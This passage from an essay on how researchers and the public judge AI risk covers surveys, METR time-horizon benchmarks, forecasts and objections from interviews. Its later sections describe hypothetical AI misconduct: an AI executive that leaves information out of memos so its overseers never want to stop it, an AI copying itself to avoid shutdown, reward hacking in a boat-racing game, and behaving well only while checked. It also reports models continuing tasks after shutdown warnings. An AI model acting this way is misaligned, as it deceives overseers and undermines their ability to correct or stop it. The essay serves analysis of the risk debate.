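Grace's reply is strongest against the charge that worried people filled in the survey and everyone else ignored it. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was still 5%. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were afraid of it.

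Her answer to van Erven is weaker, and she concedes part of his point. As she says, it isn't clear what respondents imagined when they gave a probability, and many may have meant some kind of severe disempowerment rather than literal extinction. This matters a lot for judging how well researchers understand the argument, because a respondent who had worked through training, goals and power could give the same 5% as one who was thinking of a war between countries with autonomous weapons.

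Some critics also suspect that "5%" is what people write when they mean "very unlikely". A study that Grace discusses supports this. Participants gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and that someone who really meant one in a million would surely write 0% or 1%.

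The median answer to the general question about extinction risk was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and a similar question in 2016 also gave 5%. This steadiness is suspicious because researchers' timelines changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which they gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Perhaps researchers think the danger doesn't depend on the date, or perhaps 5% is a stock answer for something they consider unlikely but can't rule out. Either way, the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously. Grace mainly uses it for that purpose and doesn't treat the figure as a reliable forecast.

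The AI Impacts results also bear on Field's explanation. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave only somewhat higher probabilities than those who hadn't. If unfamiliarity were the main source of scepticism, the difference should be large. This doesn't settle the matter, because people can think about a subject without knowing its literature, but the sample is about 25 times the size of Field's.

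Researchers still use the question as a standard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The models' median was 10%, and they agreed with each other far more closely than the researchers did. This agreement is weak evidence because the models are not independent: they were trained on largely the same writing, some of which discusses the survey of researchers.

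### Why "only 3%" doesn't mean that 97% dismiss the risk

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues, who published the analysis in March 2026, emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and used 4,260 completed responses, a response rate of about 4%. (Their stated rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.) More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

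The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer.

| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
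| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. It partly is, because it shows that most AI researchers were not preoccupied with extinction, at least in 2024.

But respondents could name only one thing, so leaving out existential risk didn't mean dismissing it. If it had, 89% of AI researchers would also have been dismissing the danger of criminals using AI, and 93% the danger to jobs. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of an election ruined by fake videos at 90% would naturally name the fake videos. So the UCL and AI Impacts results don't contradict each other.

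The 3% figure also depends on how the team drew the categories. The team put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable under disempowerment, and one saying that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. Adding these two categories to existential risk, alignment and control, and advanced AI gives up to 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That total is too high, because some of these answers must concern lesser problems and a few may be counted twice. The everyday worries can also be merged, and about a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

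More researchers named public misunderstanding as their biggest worry than named existential risk. The misunderstanding they described was often the opposite of the one that worries AI safety researchers. One cited people's inability to see that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". This researcher would probably attribute the fear that an AI system will pursue its own goals to a poor understanding of AI. Many safety researchers would disagree and say that the researcher has understood too little.

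Respondents' beliefs about AGI partly explain what they worry about. The survey didn't define AGI, but 51% thought it was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who didn't. This makes sense, since a person who doesn't expect very capable AI has no need to ask what goals it would have. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI doesn't necessarily make people more cautious.

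O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology, and that policymakers should work with them on present harms instead of speculating about future ones. The survey supports the claim about researchers' views better than the advice to policymakers, because what researchers worry about most doesn't establish whether a less common worry is justified. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that the people closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, as the certainty trough predicts. But they found that worries varied greatly among researchers, and fifty researchers who were each completely certain about a different danger would have produced the same table.

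### How researchers differ from the public

AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public, but they see many of the same dangers. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When asked to pick possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

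American results look similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a Pew Research Center comparison of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other adults, from the second half of 2024.

| Expect AI to have a positive effect over 20 years on | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

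The experts may know more about what AI can do for medicine. They may also be thinking of their own jobs, which AI has made better paid. A truck driver who expects AI to harm the way people work isn't necessarily misinformed about the technology, because it can replace truck drivers even if it helps AI experts.

Experts who are hopeful about AI can still think its risks are large. Luye Bao and colleagues, whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their views of both AI's risks and its benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. If a pollster asks only whether AI will do more good than harm, a scientist who expects it to cure cancer but thinks it might also end civilisation can be counted as an optimist.

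Experts and the public also differ over how fast AI will improve, which matters for the parts of the AI risk argument about capability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups for 68 forecasts. According to Stanford HAI, they agreed on questions about capability only 9% of the time, and where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. But the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Estimates that far apart can't all be good, so being an expert on AI doesn't make someone a reliable forecaster of it.

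### What has changed since 2024

The large surveys above all predate AI agents that could do much useful work. AI Impacts collected its published answers in 2023, and UCL and Pew collected theirs in 2024. A researcher who said then that AGI was too far away to worry about may well answer differently today.

There are signs that opinion has moved. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers ask the US government to support an international effort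 to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they don't ask for a slowdown. Unlike a survey, a signed statement can't measure how common a view is, because nobody counts the people who read it and decide not to sign.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the UCL survey two years earlier, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Favouring a slowdown is a stronger position than opposing the fastest possible development, so a rise from four in ten to more than half would be a real shift if the two surveys reached similar people.

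Survey answers depend on where the researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger found academics more sceptical than company researchers about AI speeding up its own development. Academics made up two-thirds of Field's earlier sample and about three-quarters of UCL's, so the people building the most capable systems are a small minority in both. Those people are best placed to see what the systems can do, but they also have the most money at stake.

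## How capability benchmarks and forecasts are read and misread

Most people never watch an AI agent do a long piece of work, so they judge what AI can do from their own use of a chatbot and from numbers in the news, such as a score on a mathematics test or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Both supporters and sceptics of the AI risk argument misread these numbers. The numbers are relevant to the argument's first and third steps, which concern what AI systems can do and how much power that could give them.

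### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If it has 200 questions and a model answers 120 correctly, the model scores 60%. That score depends on the choice of questions and on the conditions, such as whether the model can run code. It does not mean the model has 60% of an expert's ability. Someone who reads the score in a newspaper also can't tell whether the 80 questions the model missed are slightly harder than the rest or much harder.

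Progress on a benchmark tends to look slow at first. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he was slow to appreciate this equivalence. Someone who follows the headlines will probably ignore the first rise and be startled by the second.

A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, found errors in 42% of the problems. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model that solved a problem correctly got no credit if the old key had the wrong answer.

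Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. The corrections to faulty problems can't explain the whole rise. Even if the best model had lost a point on every faulty problem, it would have solved 40 of the 58 sound problems in every hundred, or 69%, which is still far below 94%. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI discloses this, but someone who sees only the score won't know it.

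### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit than a percentage. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026) describes the calculation in a technical post from March:

1. Researchers assemble about 230 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
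2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.
3. Each AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

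The curve's predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Here are two invented models with the same 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Time the task takes a human expert | Model A succeeds (β = 1) | Model B succeeds (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 98% |
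| 2 hours | **80%** | 94% |
| 4 hours | 67% | **80%** |
| 8 hours | **50%** | **50%** |
| 16 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 6% |

Models A and B have the same 50% horizon, so a headline reporting only that figure would make them seem equal. But Model B has an 80% horizon of four hours and Model A only two, so an employer with many half-day jobs should prefer B. Model A is better at the longest tasks and completes one in five of those that would take a person 32 hours.

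The gap between the two horizons can be even wider for real models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. "AI can do 12-hour tasks" and "AI can do one-hour tasks" are both fair descriptions of that model, so a campaigner can choose whichever supports their argument.

The formula can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve could only fit those failures by being shallower overall, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks.

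### The trend is firmer than any single figure

The individual figures are very rough. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done unusually well on a handful of research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. The human times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that one person's time often differs from the task's "true" length by a factor of two or three.

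*How to game the METR plot* criticizes how few tasks underlie METR's estimates. In 2025 the time horizon of the best models rose from one hour to four, and METR's original set had just 14 tasks in that range. That is too few to support conclusions about the race between the United States and China. METR has since enlarged the set, but by March 2026 it still had no task longer than 30 hours, so the best models were again approaching the limit of what it could measure.

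The doubling time is much steadier than the horizons themselves, because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Suppose METR has overestimated every task's length by a factor of two. A model with a reported horizon of four hours really has a horizon of two, and its predecessor's drops from two hours to one, but the horizon still doubled. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by even 10%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

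A straight trend in time horizons doesn't mean that ability grew steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in ability, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, required much more.

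News reports often confuse two doubling times for the length of tasks that AI can complete. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at 196 days, or between six and seven months. Growth has recently been faster, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a figure of 3.6 months from the news site The Information. But Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which applies the recent pace to the whole chart.

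The mix-up matters because differences in doubling time compound. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 13-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold. A reader who calculates exponential growth correctly but uses the wrong doubling time can therefore be off by a factor of about eight.

### What people take the horizon to mean

*How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) describes METR's chart as a sort of Rorschach test. Optimists think it shows that AGI is close, people who fear AI think it shows that catastrophe is close, and chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because of it. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do or how likely AI is to take over. METR's staff have tried to calm people down. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph" in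 many ways, a
 remark the journalist Derek Thompson quotes.

In January 2026 one of the main authors of the original paper published a list of its limits through METR. Four of them correct common mistakes:

- **An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI works unaided for eight hours.** The eight hours are the human's. AI systems are usually much faster at the tasks they can do.
- **The result doesn't cover all jobs.** Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author put one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
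- **People can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon.** Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need a far larger set of tasks to measure a horizon at that level.
- **A horizon of several years has no clear meaning yet.** Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and every task in METR's set is self-contained.

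The same author still stands by the speed of the long-run trend and the forecast that horizons would reach one month of work (167 working hours) in 2030. Even that forecast now looks slow. If models can do a 40-hour task today, their horizon has to double about two more times to reach a month, which would take a little over a year at the long-run pace and about seven months at the recent one.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

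The most serious outside criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. A program has to mark most benchmark tasks, so they need a clear right answer, which most real work doesn't have. METR rated the tasks in its original paper for "messiness". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. The models in METR's paper date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the objection to tidy tasks still applies.

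Another reason to expect a gap is that AI companies train their models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, so models improve fastest at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

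*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make the real horizon about 12 minutes.

This result is striking, but the ratio exaggerates it. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting models' results on other benchmarks into a time horizon, not from a METR measurement. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than length. If a quarter of the requests in a company's records were impossible or too vague to carry out, no system could reach 80% at any length.

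The results look less dismal at lower success rates. Naam's internal data for OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reports from it, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI is therefore probably around two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Performance also varied widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

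I think Naam is right that the public chart overstates what AI can do in ordinary work, probably by a factor of ten or more. Whether it also overstates the danger depends on how reliable the AI needs to be, which varies with the consequences of failure. A company that wants to replace an accountant needs very high reliability. A criminal who uses an agent to break into computer systems may not, because the agent can fail at nine targets and succeed at the tenth. An AI secretly trying to gain power would need reliability closer to the accountant's, since one clumsy attempt might lead people to shut it down.

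### Which scores companies show

Most readers get their benchmark scores, directly or through journalists, from the companies that sell the models, not from METR. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements for 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025.

Of the benchmarks counted, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. If a company reports that its new model scores 71% on a test that no competitor mentions, a reader can't tell whether 71% is good. The percentages slightly overstate the problem because they count each benchmark once, however often it appears. A few benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), appear repeatedly, so a reader of many announcements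 would see some familiar names.

Developers described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on how they were presenting the model. Of the people who created the benchmarks published in 2025 and cited by Western developers, 64.5% worked in industry. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements less as standard measurements than as material they can adapt to a story of progress.

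That conclusion is fair for announcements but may not hold for everything companies publish. The study left out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers usually report safety tests. One person also did most of the categorizing, although the others reviewed it.

For the AI risk argument, the subject of the tests matters more than their number. Among the 15 most popular benchmarks, 41.7% of mentions were for tests that include mathematics, while the argument's third step is about abilities like strategy, hacking and persuasion. A person who follows AI only through company announcements will hear a lot about mathematics competitions and could reasonably ask what they have to do with losing control of the world. High mathematics scores are indirect evidence that training can produce expert ability where a program can check the answers, which is true of some kinds of hacking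 but much less true of persuasion.

### Free chatbots and paid agents

People also judge AI by what it does for them, which varies from user to user. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* describes a divide that had opened by July 2026 between "power users", who have AI build software and run long research tasks with little help, and most other users, who treat it as a smarter search bar.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, so roughly one user in 18 paid. Only some subscribers ran coding agents. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. People who ask a free chatbot for recipes understandably disagree with those who leave twenty agents running overnight about whether AI is a big deal.

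The divide could explain some of the trouble newcomers have with the argument's first step. Unlike people who have watched an agent pursue a goal over many hours, those who have only seen a chatbot answer questions must take it on trust that AI systems can do this. But heavy users mostly see AI work on software, where it is strongest, and may assume that it is as good at everything else. Neither group learns much about whether an AI system's goals are the right ones.

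Axios's figures show who pays for AI, but they don't measure who understands it. Researchers could measure understanding directly by giving free and paid users of similar age and education the same test of what AI can already do. Paid users might not do much better. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who used AI often tended to answer questions about its future more like low scorers than high scorers. But that survey asked how often people used AI, so someone who only asked it for recipes could count as a frequent user.

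### Forecasts as a delayed knowledge test

Although a test of what AI can do goes out of date, a forecast can be scored later, once the outcome is known. Nobody could have looked up the answers when making the forecast, so it tests whether people understood how fast AI was improving.

In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

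Epoch AI looked at a separate set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found most of the medians fairly close. The table includes both, along with a forecast that Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 (median, scored by Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, at the end of 2025 (median, scored by Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
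| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| When the 80% time horizon would reach 3 hours (most of Todd's fellow forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | About 12 hours within weeks; about a working week by November |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
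| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

The worst miss is in the last row. AI researchers who had published at top conferences expected to wait about 30 years for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI announced a solution to one less than two years later. Todd adds that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, the public had been more hopeful than the experts about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, so knowing more about the field seems to have made forecasts worse here. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, and had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, as many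 mathematicians would have.

Whether forecasters underestimated AI depends on which forecasters one asks, as the two FrontierMath forecasts show. The typical respondent in the set that Epoch AI scored expected 40% by the end of 2025. Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, even though he made his forecast later and was more bullish than most of his panel. The score was already 24% at the start of 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had taken the test. Perhaps the first group expected more because it followed AI more closely.

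Cotra's error is informative because her arithmetic was correct. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That gives somewhat under 20 hours by December, which she raised to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. She expected horizons to keep doubling, so exponential growth bias can't explain the error. She was unsure how fast they were doubling and chose a figure between the slow trend and the fast one. Todd describes making the same mistake.

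The wrong forecasts are not independent. Progress sped up after 2024, so anyone who expected a return to the older, slower trend was bound to be wrong about mathematics, coding and time horizons. Ten wrong forecasts that share this cause should count as closer to one error than to ten. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people would look prudent and the company leaders foolish.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. The absence of large effects is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology predicts. Revenue fits their view less well, since customers were paying for AI sooner than superforecasters expected.

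### From the pace of AI to the chance of catastrophe

People who underestimated AI's progress may not have underestimated its danger by much. Carlsmith's six premises allow a rough check. In 2021 he gave the first, that powerful planning systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, a 65% chance. If the last two years made that certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same, his estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from about 5% to about 8%. That is a real increase, but it is unlikely to persuade a sceptic.

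Faster progress makes a bigger difference if it also changes the other premises. For instance, developers may have less time to learn how to build systems that don't seek power. If that raised the probability of Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 60%, the overall probability would be about 12%. Someone else might lower the probability of the same premise, arguing that more capable models have turned out to understand what people want better. An accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores doesn't help decide between these views.

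Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. AI 2027 deserves credit for that, but the AI takeover it describes depends on the AI systems' goals, and the benchmark scores and revenue figures that made the scenario look accurate don't measure those goals.

Superforecasters have misjudged how fast AI would progress, which is a good reason to distrust their dates, but it is a reason to distrust their estimates of catastrophe only if those estimates were low because they expected AI to stay weak. One forecaster may put the chance of catastrophe at 1% because she thinks AGI is fifty years away, while another may give the same figure because he expects AGI in 2028 and thinks people will control it. The first should have changed her mind a good deal since 2024, but the second has had little reason to. A pollster would have to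 ask both for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2030 to tell them apart.

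## Interviews and written objections

Polls and forecasts record what people believe about AI, but seldom why. To learn their reasons, researchers have to let people answer in their own words. One interviewer went through the AI risk argument with machine-learning researchers for up to an hour each, and a separate study asked Americans to explain briefly why they rejected a one-sentence warning. The two studies date from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work, and some of the objections hold up better today than others.

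### An hour with the argument

In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video call. Most had submitted papers to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. Gates invited researchers by email without mentioning the risks of advanced AI, and probably fewer than one in twenty replied. Ninety per cent of the interviewees were men, and half were 30 or younger.

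Gates built up the argument in three questions. The first was whether AI would ever be general enough to do a job like running a company, and if so when. Gates then asked what people thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The last was about the claim that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates illustrated this with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans. The humans want a one-page memo, so the AI leaves out whatever might make them say no.

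At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the claim about designers' intentions valid, and 40 never did. Fifty-five people also accepted the claim about shutdown, and 36 were against it. Since 58 people rejected the first claim at some point, at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it within the hour. Many seem to have been working out their opinion as they spoke.

Of the 55 who accepted the first claim, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. So researchers can find step 2 of the argument plausible on first hearing, as inferential distance would predict if someone explains the steps in order. Some may also have agreed out of politeness, because Gates was making the case as well as recording reactions, and often argued back. Gates also tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or very unlikely to say yes, so the result of 24 yes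 answers out of 58 overstates how often people did. About half of those who answered a later email reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but this was more common among people who had *not* accepted the claim about designers' intentions, so it can't simply mean that Gates persuaded them.

One person labelled most of the answers, and nobody systematically checked the labels. In *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, Shermohammed and Gates (2023) also drew lessons for recruiting people to alignment research, which gave them an interest in which objections seemed answerable. The interviews are a good guide to which objections exist but a much poorer guide to how common each one is. Field later used several of the objections as survey statements.

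### A few lines from the public

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans on a paid survey site whether they agreed, and why. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed, but not those of the people who agreed, many of whom had simply repeated that AI was a risk. The study therefore provides little evidence about why people accept the warning.

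| Theme | Share of the 342 | What the comment disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | How important the risk is, not any step |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | The conclusion, often without naming a step |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | The timing of steps 1 and 3 |
| People will control AI | 9% | Steps 2 and 4 |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | Usually no step |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or independent enough | 5% | Steps 1 and 3 |
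| It is science fiction | 3% | No step, only where the idea came from |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Step 3 |

The most common objection is to the statement's comparison of AI to nuclear war, rather than to the AI risk argument itself. Someone can disagree with the comparison and still want the government to do something about AI. Respondents younger than the median age were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43% versus 28%), and many comments mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out.

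People don't always know why they hold an opinion, and may give a reason only because a survey asks for one. A man who dislikes technology companies might write "AI isn't sentient" because it was the first objection that came to mind, so answering it would not change his opinion. Trötzmüller and Gates turned the objections from the interviews into an interactive guide, *AI Safety Arguments*, where readers choose an objection and get a counterargument. They worry that answering every objection with a page of text may make some readers resistant.

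### "We can switch it off"

Gates's interviewees objected to step 4, that people will lose control. They said that people could physically stop the system, that humans or other AI systems would watch over it, or that developers could avoid telling it about the off switch.

Someone who imagines AI as an appliance misses the off-switch problem because they have no reason to expect it to resist being turned off. Gates replied that a system that reasons as well as a person would expect people to try to stop it and could copy itself to other computers first. It would also learn about off switches while finding its way around the world, even if nobody told it about them. The AI chief executive with its one-page memo uses a less obvious method and keeps its owners from ever wanting to turn it off.

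A sceptic who knows all this can answer that the reply assumes a great deal. The system would have to care about avoiding shutdown, hide this, find other computers powerful enough to run it, and make no serious mistake while its owners were watching. The owners could also use a second AI to check the memo. This is a real disagreement about how capable such a system would be compared with the people and systems monitoring it. A related argument is that humanity will have several separate opportunities to prevent a catastrophe. These would help little if people failed to notice them, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the argument isn't a compelling reason to give the risk low priority.

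In 2022 Gates conceded that existing systems did nothing like resisting shutdown. That is no longer true, since some leading models have carried on with a task after a shutdown warning, although clear instructions usually prevented this. The Medicare breach showed a more ordinary problem, which is that people can make use of an off switch only if they know they need it. The Australian government did not hear of the breach for months. Still, the owner of a model that carries on with mathematics problems can unplug the computers it runs on, so the objection that people can physically switch AI off has held up better than the claim that AI would never resist.

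### "It only does what it is told"

About 30 of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote that people would control AI. Many thought this was true by definition, because they believed AI can only do what people program or tell it to do. Some pointed out that chatbots already filter out illegal or sexual content. They were rejecting step 2, and most of them probably didn't know that developers train this behaviour instead of programming it.

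The usual reply is that an AI can cause problems by doing exactly what it is told. Gates gave the example of an AI playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The designers wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points, so it drove in circles collecting bonuses that kept reappearing in one corner of the course.

AI researchers generally know that this happens. In the interviews, about 30% of those who worked on reinforcement learning, where such mistakes are familiar, rejected the claim about designers' intentions, compared with 57% of those who worked on computer vision. Each group had only about 20 people, so the gap may be partly due to chance. The researchers who rejected the claim mostly said that developers would choose better rewards or test systems before using them, or that ordinary progress would solve the problem.

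There is a good case for the last of these, though Gates found it puzzling. Anyone watching the boat could see the mistake, and no company could sell a product that behaved like that. Customers want AI that does what they mean, so companies have a strong reason to provide it. A supporter of the AI risk argument can accept all of this and still worry about faults that tests don't reveal, such as when a system behaves well only while people are checking. Explaining how training works won't settle that disagreement.

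Other interviewees said that humans have alignment problems too. Gates answered that most humans have little power, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI could have far stranger values. A sceptic might bring up corporations again, since they are powerful but laws and competitors mostly restrain them.

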